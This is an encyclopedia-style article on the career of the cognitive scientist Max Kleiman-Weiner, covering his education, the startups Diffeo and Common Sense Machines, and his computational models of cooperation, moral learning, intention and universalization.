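# Max Kleiman-Weiner: career and research from MIT to the University of Washington

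## Education, companies and university posts

Max Kleiman-Weiner is an American computational cognitive scientist and an assistant professor at the University of Washington. He builds mathematical models of how people cooperate and make moral judgments, and uses them to study and design AI systems. He also co-founded the AI companies Diffeo, which Salesforce bought in 2019, and Common Sense Machines, which Google bought in January 2026.

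Computational cognitive science studies the mind by building models precise enough to run on a computer and test against people's behavior. Many psychological theories exist only in words, such as the theory that people blame someone more for a harm he intended than for one he merely foresaw. A computational cognitive scientist turns such a theory into a program that takes in a story and outputs a blame rating, such as 70 out of 100. Volunteers rate the same stories, and the researcher checks how closely their ratings match the program's. The researcher can then see which stories the model gets wrong, which is rarely possible with a theory stated only in words.

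Much of Kleiman-Weiner's modeling concerns theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend from what they do. On his homepage, he stresses that people can often do this from just a few observations, and asks whether machines could learn from people "as quickly and intuitively as we do".

A standard tool for modeling such inferences, and one that runs through his work, is Bayesian inference. It means updating the probability of each hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis predicted the observations. For a hypothesis h and an observation d, the rule is

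P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, P(d | h) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the overall probability of the observation, which makes the results add up to one. Suppose a woman walks past one café to reach another further on. An onlooker starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that she prefers the second café and a 70 percent chance that she doesn't care. Someone with the preference would walk past the first café nine times in ten, and someone without it only one time in ten. Multiplying gives 0.27 and 0.07, so the probability that she prefers the second café rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 79 percent. Now suppose that she has seen a "closed" sign on the first café's door. Both hypotheses then predict the same walk, and the onlooker's estimate stays at about 30 percent. What she believes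 changes what her walk reveals about what she wants, so a model of theory of mind has to handle beliefs and desires together.

### Education and fellowships

Kleiman-Weiner earned a BS in biological sciences from Stanford in 2009, with honors in neuroscience, according to his curriculum vitae, *Max Kleiman-Weiner*. With John Huguenard as his adviser, he studied the rhythmic activity that passes back and forth between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. His honors thesis covered two influences on this rhythm: GABA-A receptors, through which neurons inhibit one another, and SK channels, which quiet a neuron after it fires by letting potassium out. In a related 2009 paper, he and his co-authors found that stronger inhibition in the thalamus reduced both the rhythm and absence seizures, the brief lapses of awareness that occur in one form of epilepsy. Stanford gave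 him its Deans' Award and its Firestone Medal for research, and he had won a Goldwater Scholarship, a national award for science undergraduates, the year before. His last paper on thalamic rhythms came out in 2020, when he had been working on moral psychology for years.

Kleiman-Weiner studied at Merton College, Oxford, from 2009 to 2011 on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to do graduate study in Britain. He earned two master's degrees there, in applied statistics and experimental psychology, which he dates to 2010 and 2012. Tim Behrens, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain makes decisions, supervised his thesis on hierarchical neural network models of decision making. Kleiman-Weiner had moved from studying cells with electrodes to studying decisions with statistical models.

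Kleiman-Weiner, who speaks Mandarin, was a Fulbright Fellow in Beijing from 2011 to 2012. He worked on child nutrition with the economist Scott Rozelle at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Rural Education Action Program, a research group based at Stanford. He had already helped teach a Stanford course on the economic development of Greater China in 2009, and was second author of a 2010 survey of anemia among elementary-school children in poor counties of Shaanxi province. Two 2013 papers tested remedies for poor nutrition. One compared eggs with chewable vitamins as a way to raise both nutrition and test scores, and the other found that supplements containing several micronutrients reduced both anemia and anxiety. This work did not involve models of the mind, but it gave him experience with experiments outside the laboratory.

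He was a doctoral student in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences from 2012 to 2018, advised by Josh Tenenbaum, a leading figure in Bayesian models of cognition. The rest of his committee broadly reflected his interests. Drazen Prelec works on the economics and psychology of decisions, Rebecca Saxe on theory of mind in the brain, and Fiery Cushman, at Harvard, on moral judgment. His thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, won the Cognitive Science Society's Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2019.

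Fellowships from the National Science Foundation and the Hertz Foundation, a private funder of doctoral students in science and engineering, paid for these years. Kleiman-Weiner was a teaching assistant for MIT's computational cognitive science course three years in a row, and in 2016 he won the department's Angus MacDonald Award for undergraduate teaching for this work. He also won $10,000 in both 2015 and 2016 for taking first place in Pokerbots, an MIT contest in which entrants write programs that play poker against each other.

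After his doctorate, from 2018 to 2020, he was both a research scientist at MIT and a fellow at Harvard, where he studied moral judgment and teamwork. His fellowship spanned the Data Science Initiative, the Mind Brain Behavior initiative and the Center for Research on Computation and Society; Harvard CRCS's *Max Kleiman-Weiner* now lists him among the center's alumni. As co-principal investigator, mostly with Tenenbaum, he had $228,250 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for "reverse-engineering the moral mind", $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, to study fair cooperation, and a share in a $355,000 project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Another Templeton grant, for $1 million, followed in 2020.

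Several students he supervised in this period became his co-authors. Michael Shum and Jack Serrino, both master's students, each shared first authorship with him on a paper about inferring who is on whose side in a group. Rose Wang and Sarah Wu, then undergraduates, led a prize-winning paper on collaboration. The only academic position Kleiman-Weiner lists for 2021 to 2024 is associate at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. His main occupation in those years seems to have been his second company.

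### Diffeo

The first company grew out of an icebreaker at the Hertz Foundation's summer workshops, according to the foundation's *How Hertz Helped an AI Company Take Shape* (2022). Physicists John Frank and Dan Roberts sat next to each other on the bus to the 2010 workshop and started talking about AI. Frank had just sold MetaCarta, a startup whose software linked documents to places on a map. At the next year's workshop, the organizers put Frank and Roberts in a brainstorming group with Kleiman-Weiner, who had just become a Hertz Fellow, and asked each group to draft a future TED talk.

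The group chose Wikipedia and asked whether a program could predict what new information people would add to it. The three wrote code that used Wikipedia's edit history to measure how long it took editors to cite a news article after it was published. The average was about a year. Some pages were updated within minutes or hours, while others went unchanged until an editor took an interest and looked for missing information. A program that showed the right article to the right editor on the day it was published would remove most of that delay.

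Software was poor at telling what was relevant. Frank gave the example of automatic alerts he received for "John R. Frank" that were about other men of that name. Google's software couldn't tell which ones were about him, though he could at a glance. Even an article about the right John Frank may contain nothing new. Keyword search is also of little help to someone who doesn't yet know which keywords matter.

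To get other researchers working on this, the three proposed a public contest to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosts. Their contest, TREC Knowledge Base Acceleration, ran from 2012 to 2014. Each entrant's program searched a stream of news articles and blog posts for those that should change the profile of a given entity, such as a person or an organization. The documents' time stamps were essential because they let the organizers test what a program would have recommended on a particular day, before anyone had edited the page. Kleiman-Weiner told the foundation that the founders started Diffeo in 2012 to gather this collection, which he put at billions of documents.

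According to Frank, all the algorithms did worse than random in the first year, offering so many irrelevant links that they wasted the user's time. But the contest provided a way to measure the failure and led to two improvements. First, researchers found that people digest a new document faster when the program presents it as a possible connection between two people or organizations, with a snippet of text that explains the connection. The second improvement came from a bug. Roberts had written a simple baseline program that scored well even though most of what it returned did not match the target article. He found that a sign error had inverted part of the ranking, moving documents from far down the list to the top. This helped because an ordinary ranking favors documents that resemble what the user already has, and these often repeat what the user knows, while the inverted ranking favored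 missing information. The founders built this into the product as a ranking by novelty.

According to the Hertz Foundation's *Artificial intelligence powering Salesforce*, Diffeo's software read the document a user was working on in Word, Outlook or a wiki editor, picked out the named entities, and suggested related ones that the text lacked. The foundation also reports that by 2015 roughly one recommendation in three showed the user a useful relationship that was new to them. Like most of the story, that figure comes from the founders through the foundation, which had funded their studies and whose members had invested in the company, so it is best read as the company's own estimate. The account of the first contest is easier to trust, since the founders had no reason to make it sound worse than it was.

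From 2014 to 2017 Kleiman-Weiner was also co-principal investigator on a $2.6 million grant from Memex, a DARPA program to build better search tools for specialized parts of the web. The grant funded work on deciding, with as little human help as possible, which mentions in a large body of text refer to the same person or thing, a task called coreference resolution. In 2016 the founders patented a method of "entity-centric knowledge discovery".

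All three were graduate students at the start. Frank suspended his doctorate to lead the company. Roberts was chief technology officer, as the Hertz Foundation's *Dan Roberts, PhD* records, and Kleiman-Weiner was chief scientist. Both stayed in their doctoral programs, so Kleiman-Weiner was at Diffeo throughout his doctorate. The company's clients included research analysts, and in 2016 it moved into financial services by buying a firm called Meta (unrelated to Facebook's parent, which took that name later). In 2017 it entered a five-month startup program run by Salesforce, which makes customer-management software. Salesforce bought Diffeo in 2019, when it had 22 people, and the product is now part of Salesforce as Einstein Relationship Insights. Kleiman-Weiner lists a post as principal researcher at Salesforce for 2019 only.

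### Common Sense Machines

In 2020 Kleiman-Weiner co-founded Common Sense Machines with Tejas Kulkarni, who had worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The Hertz Foundation reported in 2022 that the company drew on research Kleiman-Weiner had begun during his doctorate. At that time, the company aimed to develop AI that learns to build 3D models of the world, which autonomous systems could use to perceive and reason about everyday objects, spaces and agents.

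The company ended up selling a narrower product, Cube, which turned a sketch, a photograph or a line of text into a textured 3D mesh. Such a mesh is a surface made of many small flat faces with an image wrapped around it, and game engines can use it directly. Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm that represented the company in its sale, described the business as turning 2D images into "game-ready 3D assets". Making objects for games is a much more limited task than giving a machine common sense about the physical world, but both need a program that can work out a solid shape from a flat picture.

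Sources differ on Kleiman-Weiner's job at the company. The Hertz Foundation's undated profile, *Max Kleiman-Weiner, PhD*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive officer. It treats the Harvard fellowship as past and leaves out the University of Washington, so it probably dates from between 2020 and 2024. His curriculum vitae, as of November 2025, gives "Co-Founder & Chief Scientist" for the whole period from 2020. So does his University of Washington faculty page, *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, but universities usually take such details from the professor, so it may not be independent evidence. He may have run the company early on and then given up the title, or the foundation may have made a mistake; the same profile dates his Marshall Scholarship to 2011, the year it ended. Chief scientist is the better-supported title, at least for the last stretch before the sale.

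Google bought the company in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*, the company had around twelve employees, was last valued at $15 million, and sold for an undisclosed price. The Decoder, citing the technology news outlet The Information, also reported that the team was joining Google DeepMind. The law firm's January 27 notice confirms the sale to Google but does not mention DeepMind.

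### The University of Washington

Kleiman-Weiner had returned to academia more than a year before the sale. In 2024 the University of Washington appointed him assistant professor of marketing and international business in its Foster School of Business, with an adjunct post in computer science and engineering. His work modeling moral judgment overlaps with marketing research, which studies how people choose and how they judge one another, and many marketing scholars trained as psychologists. He had been speaking at business schools' meetings on judgment and decision making since 2016, including at Boston College and Boston University. The university lists his expertise as artificial intelligence and consumer behavior.

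He leads the Computational Minds and Machines lab, which works on human social intelligence and AI. He recruits doctoral students through both the business school and the computer science department. *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, a short biography from MATS, a program that trains AI alignment researchers, listed only these university roles in December 2025, a month before Google bought the startup.

Since then he appears to have added a post at Google. By July 2026 his profile on the social network Bluesky, as mirrored by Flashes, read "professor at university of washington and scientist at Google DeepMind". Bluesky users write their own profiles, so this is his description of himself, though seen second hand. He most likely joined through the sale of the startup, whose team was reported to be going to DeepMind, but the profile does not mention the startup. His start date at DeepMind, his exact title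 and how he divides his time are not public.

Kleiman-Weiner's professorship is certain, but the DeepMind post is known only from his own one-line statement. His homepage did not mention DeepMind in July 2026, but its list of publications stopped at 2023, so he had evidently not kept it up to date. The university's page still listed him as chief scientist of Common Sense Machines, which Google had by then bought.

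## Doctoral work with Josh Tenenbaum: models of cooperation and moral learning

In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), Kleiman-Weiner asked what people must compute to cooperate and to judge one another morally. Two strangers who want to work together have to decide whether to trust each other, who does what, and how to split the proceeds. They usually have little evidence, and the situation may be new to them. He studied the problem on three time scales: how evolution could produce minds that cooperate without being exploited by cheats, how children learn whose interests matter, and how people read one another's intentions in the moment.

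He described his method as reverse-engineering, by which he meant specifying the capacities that psychologists had proposed, such as theory of mind, precisely enough to rebuild them in a machine. Game theorists already had precise models of cooperation, but each worked in only one game.

Tenenbaum co-wrote the papers behind all six research chapters of the thesis, and Kleiman-Weiner credits him in the acknowledgments with shaping every one. Saxe, a member of the thesis committee, co-wrote the chapter on moral learning. The thesis won a $10,000 Glushko prize. The Cognitive Science Society awards up to five of these prizes a year.

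### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Reciprocity is a leading explanation of how cooperation evolves among unrelated, self-interested individuals. People may help those who have helped them (direct reciprocity) or those they have seen help others (indirect reciprocity). Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same pair plays many times, a rule called tit-for-tat does well. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move.

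Kleiman-Weiner objects that such a rule only makes sense in a game with two labeled moves. "Copy your partner's last move" is no help to someone who borrowed a neighbor's ladder yesterday and must decide today which of two friends gets a spare ticket. Tit-for-tat also doesn't account for why a partner refused to help. He may be selfish, he may have made a mistake, or he may be rightly withholding help from a cheat.

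His alternative is a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It began as a thesis chapter and reached print seven years later in the journal PNAS, as *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). His co-authors were Tenenbaum, the cooperation researcher David Rand, and Alejandro Vientós, a former student of his. The player has no list of moves. It has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected number:

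U_i = R_i + Σ R_j · B_ij(U = U_i)

Here R_i is player i's own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another player j, and the sum runs over all the other players. B_ij(U = U_i) is i's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that j has the same utility function as i. A Reciprocator gives j's payoff as much weight as its own if it is certain that j is also a Reciprocator, and no weight if it is certain that j is not. It will therefore give up c of its own payoff to give someone a benefit b only when b times its degree of belief that the recipient is a Reciprocator is greater than c.

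The main rivals are a Selfish player, who counts only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player, who counts everyone's equally. Players can't see each other's utility functions, so the Reciprocator uses Bayesian inference to estimate them from behavior. It works out what each type would do and gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is the chance that a player acts at random by mistake. Every other action gets ε divided by the number of actions available.

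For example, suppose Alice can keep her money or pay 1 to give Bob 3, and she keeps it. Before she chooses, Bob, a Reciprocator, assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice being one too, 0.25 to her being Selfish and 0.25 to her being Altruistic. The error rate is 0.025. A Selfish Alice would keep the money. An Altruistic Alice would give, since 3 − 1 is more than 0. A Reciprocator Alice, who starts with the same 0.5 belief about Bob, would also give, since 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

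| Alice's type | Belief before | Probability of keeping | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.2438 | 0.96 |
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | 0.02 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 | 0.01 |

When it is Bob's turn to give or keep on the same terms, he keeps. Giving would be worthwhile only if he thought the probability that Alice is a Reciprocator was above one third, and his estimate has fallen to about 0.02.

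Now suppose that Bob had first kept his money in front of Alice. If Alice were a Reciprocator, she would have concluded that he was probably Selfish and kept hers in return. Both a Selfish player and a Reciprocator would now refuse, so when Alice refuses, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to about 66 percent, and he gives next time. Bob would also keep giving after a mistaken refusal if he already trusted Alice. If he were 99 percent sure that she was a Reciprocator, with the remaining 1 percent split evenly between the other types, one refusal would lower his belief only to about 71 percent.

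To do this, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Earlier models cut off this regress at a fixed depth, which takes a lot of computation and can make the beliefs unstable. Kleiman-Weiner instead tracks what each group of players has seen together. Bob's model of Alice's beliefs is whatever an outside observer would conclude from the events they both witnessed. This is exact as long as both saw the same thing.

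### What the simulations found

To test the Reciprocator outside the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers built a Game Generator, a program that creates a new game for every interaction. In each game, one of two or three players chooses among several options. Each option either does nothing or helps another player, usually by reducing the chooser's own payoff. The options have no labels, so players have to judge them by their payoffs and can't apply a rule like tit-for-tat.

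Populations of 10 players then evolved. At each step, one random player usually copied another player's type, favoring high earners, but very occasionally switched to a random type. Selfish players dominated when each pair played only one or two rounds. With three or more, the Reciprocator was the most common type. With nine, it beat the Selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of actions were errors. Average payoffs rose wherever the Reciprocator was common, so it won by cooperating.

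The same player also produced indirect reciprocity when each pair met only once but others could watch. The Reciprocator took over once enough interactions were public, about half of them in the thesis version. Watching others also made it easier to tell Reciprocators from Altruists, because both start out generous but only Altruists keep giving to players whom everyone knows to be Selfish.

When every interaction was public, the Reciprocator could tolerate action error rates above 20 percent, but it failed once perception errors reached 7.5 percent. Everyone sees an action error and can allow for it, whereas a perception error gives players different evidence while each assumes that the others saw what he saw, so their beliefs diverge. This is a serious weakness in the model as an account of indirect reciprocity, because real reputations depend heavily on hearsay and partial views.

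The researchers also tested the Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 100, against strategies that others had designed for that game. These included tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, constant cooperation, constant defection, and a strategy designed to extort an unequal share. Without the Reciprocator, the best cooperative strategy when both players moved at once was win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. When they took turns, it was Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again. Both lost to constant defection once errors exceeded about 10 percent. The Reciprocator did best in both formats across nearly all the settings tested, even at two to three times that error rate. Constant defection still won when games were very short, errors were very frequent, or cooperating gave the partner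 barely more than the cooperator gave up.

### Limits of the Reciprocator

The Reciprocator values only those it takes to be its own type, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". If Alice gives after Bob, a Reciprocator, has refused her, he concludes that she is almost certainly Altruistic and so stops valuing her welfare. Exploiting unconditional givers helps the Reciprocator in evolution, because defectors can easily exploit a population full of such givers. But this behavior makes the Reciprocator less convincing as a model of human morality, since people generally admire unconditional kindness.

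The Reciprocator also starts with information that tit-for-tat lacks. Its initial beliefs cover exactly the types in the tournament, and its calculations use the error rate. Part of its lead in noisy games may therefore come from information the researchers built in. They suggest that later versions could discover new types on their own. Another thesis chapter, written with Tenenbaum and Penghui Zhou, offers a possible starting point. It presents a method for inferring strategies in repeated games without fixing a list beforehand. When applied to records of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, the method found strategies that earlier work had not anticipated.

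The researchers argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator, because the only signal is cooperative behavior, which requires making real sacrifices. But the Selfish player in these simulations just takes the best payoff in the current game. The tournament didn't include a more patient cheat, who could build trust in games where cooperation requires little sacrifice and betray it in a game where it requires a lot.

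Finally, the games are abstract. Every player knows the payoffs, and in the Game Generator the receiver of a gift always gains more than the giver loses. There were no human participants, so the results show that theory of mind can be beneficial, but not whether human cooperation works this way. The researchers also suggest that the rewards of cooperation may have driven the evolution of theory of mind. The simulations support only half of that argument, because they measure what agents with theory of mind gain from cooperation but leave out the large amount of energy that big brains need for the extra thinking.

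### Learning whose welfare counts

The Reciprocator's formula specifies whose welfare it counts, but children have to learn this. Societies also differ on the answer. Some treat favoring a relative for a job as corruption, while others treat it as a duty. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017), which Kleiman-Weiner wrote with Saxe and Tenenbaum, presents a model of how a child could learn whose welfare to count from watching a few people make choices.

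The model assumes that people weigh one another's welfare by six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. Leaving aside the weight on oneself, the value that person i places on person j is

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ w_p · f_p(i, j)

where f_p(i, j) is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, w_p is the weight i gives that principle, and φ_ij is any personal feeling i has for j beyond the principles. A child who sees an aunt repeatedly put her relatives first can infer that she gives kin a high weight, and can then predict how she will treat a cousin the child has never met. The learner also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so that watching one member reveals something about the rest.

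The researchers tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly made by its relatives and other members of its group. It soon estimated their weights well, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain.

Learners can know other people's values without adopting them, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways in which learners set their own weights. In external alignment, learners move toward the values of people they care about, starting with a parent. This can pass on morals and spread those of an admired leader, but it can only blend values that someone already holds. In internal alignment, learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings. The paper's example is a father with homophobic views who discovers that his own child is gay. Under his principles, he should value the child less than he does, and he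 can remove the conflict by giving more weight to all people. The researchers acknowledge that he might instead make an exception for his child, or love the child less. Conversely, a learner with impartial values who comes to hate one outsider may narrow those values.

They then simulated the evolution of whole societies, starting from narrow values. When people formed new attachments at random, often across group lines, values broadened over the generations, and more attachments sped this up. When people became attached mainly to those they met most often, values changed much more slowly. Without internal alignment, values did not shift significantly toward impartiality. This gives a precise reason why segregation might hold back moral change, but it remains a hypothesis. The researchers set the attachments by hand, chose the six principles themselves, and did not test children.

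### Cooperating on a grid

Kleiman-Weiner tested his account of cooperation in the moment on people. In most laboratory games, a player cooperates by pressing a designated button, but in life cooperating takes a series of actions, none of which is cooperative in itself. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), his paper with Tenenbaum and Mark Ho, Joseph Austerweil and Michael Littman of Brown University, uses simple video games in which cooperating also takes a series of moves.

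Two players each steer a colored circle around a grid. A player loses a point for each attempted move. A player who reaches a square of their own color earns ten points and ends the round, so both players score only if they arrive on the same turn. They can't occupy the same square or pass through each other. In some layouts one player has to take a detour or wait so that both can score, while the other could rush ahead and win alone.

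The model has two ways of planning. To compete, a player pursues its own points and assumes that the other is heading for the nearest goal. To cooperate, it imagines a single agent that controls both circles and wants the best total score, works out that agent's plan, and carries out its own part. This is a formal version of what philosophers and psychologists call joint intention, in which each person plans what "we" will do. The player then uses Bayesian inference to judge from its partner's moves whether the partner is competing or cooperating, and does the same. If one player has taken the detour before, the model predicts that the same player will take it again, so a division of roles emerges without discussion.

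About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. In every game some pairs settled into cooperation, more often where rushing ahead brought no advantage. The model's predicted cooperation rate for each pair correlated with the actual rate at 0.96 or 0.97 in all four games. Versions that could only compete or only cooperate did worse, and in one game their correlations were close to zero. The full model's correlations are high partly because it was given a pair's earlier rounds before predicting the next, and pairs tend to repeat themselves. The comparison with the simpler versions is better evidence that players switch between competitive and cooperative planning.

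According to Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, people could often tell from one ambiguous move whether a partner meant to cooperate, and they cooperated in return even when the next round used a different game. The thesis also covers how people divide the reward after successful teamwork. In experiments with the psychologist Alex Shaw and Tenenbaum, people cared about efficiency, equality, and whether others would see them as impartial. The model explains this by having a player apply theory of mind to itself and predict how its choice will look to others.

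### Intended outcomes and side effects

Moral judgment often depends on whether someone meant to cause a harm or merely foresaw it. Earlier computer models could infer beliefs and desires from behavior, but not intentions. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (2015), by Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg, Sydney Levine and Tenenbaum, shows how to infer intentions with inverse planning, which means inferring people's goals by asking which goals would make their actions sensible.

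The model represents a decision as a diagram that links the available actions to their outcomes, and the outcomes to what the person wants. It then uses a counterfactual test to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. An outcome is a side effect if the person would have acted the same way even if her action had not caused it. Otherwise, she intended it.

The standard test cases are trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. She would divert it even if the side track were empty, so the one death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back toward the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. Hitting him is therefore part of her plan.

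An observer can't be sure what the bystander wants. She may value all six lives equally or have a grudge against the man on the side track. The model therefore computes the probability that she intended the harm and combines it with the number of lives saved to predict how permissible people will find her act. This could explain why moral judgments come in degrees even though many moral principles are absolute. The model closely predicted volunteers' judgments in familiar and new trolley problems, including cases where someone does the right thing for the wrong reasons. Because these stories state every option and consequence, they test how people weigh intentions and outcomes more than how people would infer them in a less clear situation.

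In 2018 Kleiman-Weiner and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern extended the approach in a paper on formal definitions of blameworthiness, intention and moral responsibility. Levine, then at Rutgers University, became one of Kleiman-Weiner's main collaborators on moral judgment, along with Cushman.

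## Moral judgment and teamwork: work with Sydney Levine, Fiery Cushman and others

Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral models based moral judgments on people's intentions and the consequences of their acts. They didn't cover acts that harm nobody but still seem wrong, such as skipping an election that one vote won't decide, or explain when it is acceptable to break a rule. He studied both problems around the time of his Harvard fellowship, mainly with Sydney Levine and Fiery Cushman.

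Levine worked with Kleiman-Weiner on the 2015 model of intention. By 2020 both were postdoctoral researchers at MIT and Harvard, according to MIT News' *How we make moral decisions*. Cushman, a Harvard psychologist, sat on Kleiman-Weiner's thesis committee, and Kleiman-Weiner lists a 2015 talk at the moral psychology laboratory that Cushman ran with Joshua Greene. Levine was first author of the two main papers the three wrote together. On the second, Kleiman-Weiner is credited with ideas, methods, supervision and editing, while Levine analyzed the data and wrote the first draft. Kleiman-Weiner and Cushman have also published on other subjects, including how people learn from one another and how people and machines fail to consider good options when planning.

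### Universalization

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Philosophers have used versions of this idea since Kant, but few psychologists had tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with what they call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

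Their main example is a lake where 20 vacationers fish. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, the fish population is unaffected, but if more than seven do, it collapses. If only one person uses the hook, that person gains and nobody loses. The group's total welfare is therefore no lower than before, and anyone who judges acts by their actual consequences should approve. Armed robbery is different because each robbery does harm by itself, so people can see that it is wrong without imagining what would happen if everyone did it.

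Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" leads to absurd answers. It would be wrong to become a dentist, since a society made up only of dentists would collapse. The researchers therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to. What matters is the number of interested parties, n_i, meaning those who would act if they saw nothing wrong with it. The model then gives the probability that someone will judge the act acceptable:

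P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n_i)) + β))

τ sets how strongly the imagined loss of welfare affects the judgment, and β sets how lenient or strict the person is when there is no loss. With τ at 3, β at −1 and a collapse that lowers U by 1, the probability is about 73 percent when too few people are interested for a collapse to happen, and about 12 percent when enough are.

About 600 people recruited online judged whether a vacationer named John could use the hook, or judged a similar story about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. In the first version, nobody else wanted to use the hook. In the second, the other 19 people all wanted to use it but had decided not to, in order to protect the fish. John knew in both versions that nobody else would use it, so his use would do no harm. Yet 76 percent of participants found using the hook acceptable in the first version, and only 44 percent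 did in the second.

The actual consequences and existing rules are the same in both versions, so models based on either predict the same moral judgment in both. The researchers also considered a pessimist who assumes that everyone interested will eventually use the hook. If 19 others used it, the lake would be doomed whatever John did, so a pessimist who cares only about the difference John makes should let him use it too.

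People might instead have read the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm. To test this, the researchers told 250 people that the other vacationers were refusing the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing and knew nothing of any danger to the fish. Although the others' behavior was identical in both cases, 51 percent approved of John using the hook when the lake had a threshold, compared with 93 percent when it had none.

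A further experiment tested whose welfare counts. John now ran a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits however many people used it, but widespread use would kill the fish that others depended on. Some followers of Kant hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. Using the oil passes that test, since John would still make money. Even so, approval fell from 71 percent when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42 percent when they did, because people were considering everyone who used the lake.

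The evidence that some people universalize is good, but the number who appear to do so is less impressive. In the most detailed experiment, 350 people each judged John's act six times, with between 0 and 19 others interested. Fifty-five percent always approved and 18 percent never did. Only the remaining 27 percent changed their answers, and the researchers fitted their formula to this group alone. They reply that they never proposed universalization as the only or even the main way people make moral judgments, and that the others may be relying on rules or actual consequences. Selecting people who changed their answers could favor any model that predicts change, but it would not explain why approval fell most steeply at the threshold, both when that lay between four and seven users and when it lay between 10 and 13.

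It is harder to say how common the habit is outside the laboratory. The researchers dropped half of the 700 people recruited for that experiment for failing control questions, some of which checked whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. In real life people often suspect that others will follow their example, and then ordinary worry about consequences may be enough to stop them.

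The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that universalization appears only in adults, usually after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common with stories such as one about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to allow it if no one else wanted one, but the difference, though real, was small. MIT News reported that most children thought taking a rock was wrong when everyone wanted one and fine when only one child did. That can only be true of a comparison between groups of children, because 79 percent of those who heard both kinds of story gave the same answer to each. Another 14 percent changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6 percent in the opposite direction.

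### Virtual bargaining

Universalization can produce a rule where none exists. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked how people decide that an existing rule doesn't apply. Their answer draws on contractualism, the view that an act is right if the people affected would agree to it, or to a rule allowing it. They propose that people sometimes imagine a negotiation and allow the rule to be broken if the negotiation would have ended in agreement. This is virtual bargaining, an idea their co-author Nick Chater of Warwick Business School had developed with Jennifer Misyak to explain how people coordinate without talking.

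The researchers wanted cases for which nobody has a ready-made answer. In their story, a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property. Each of 360 participants saw either one offer, from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son. Participants judged ten acts, from painting the neighbor's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Another 100 people said how much money they would want to let someone do these things to their own property.

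Hank can expect his neighbor to agree if the offer easily covers what the neighbor would demand. Approval did rise with the size of the offer and fall with the amount people demanded. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect, but two other theories predict both. People might want to maximize total welfare, or they might expect Hank to care somewhat about his neighbor.

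To distinguish between these theories, the researchers asked how much of the money Hank should hand over. Many participants chose an even split, as two bargainers might. Others chose roughly what the neighbor would demand, or the whole sum when the money wouldn't cover the damage. Neither rival theory predicts the full pattern alone, but the two combined could.

A second experiment, with 163 people, tested that combination. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he couldn't reach. He had also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house someone else had repainted by accident. Hank should give the money to charity if his goal is to do the most good, and he owes Carol as much as Steve if he just cares about strangers with repainted houses. Only 2 percent chose charity. Forty-two percent wanted him to accept and pay Steve alone, about 10 percent wanted him to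 pay both, and nobody wanted him to pay Carol alone. Steve seems to have a claim because Hank would have needed his consent.

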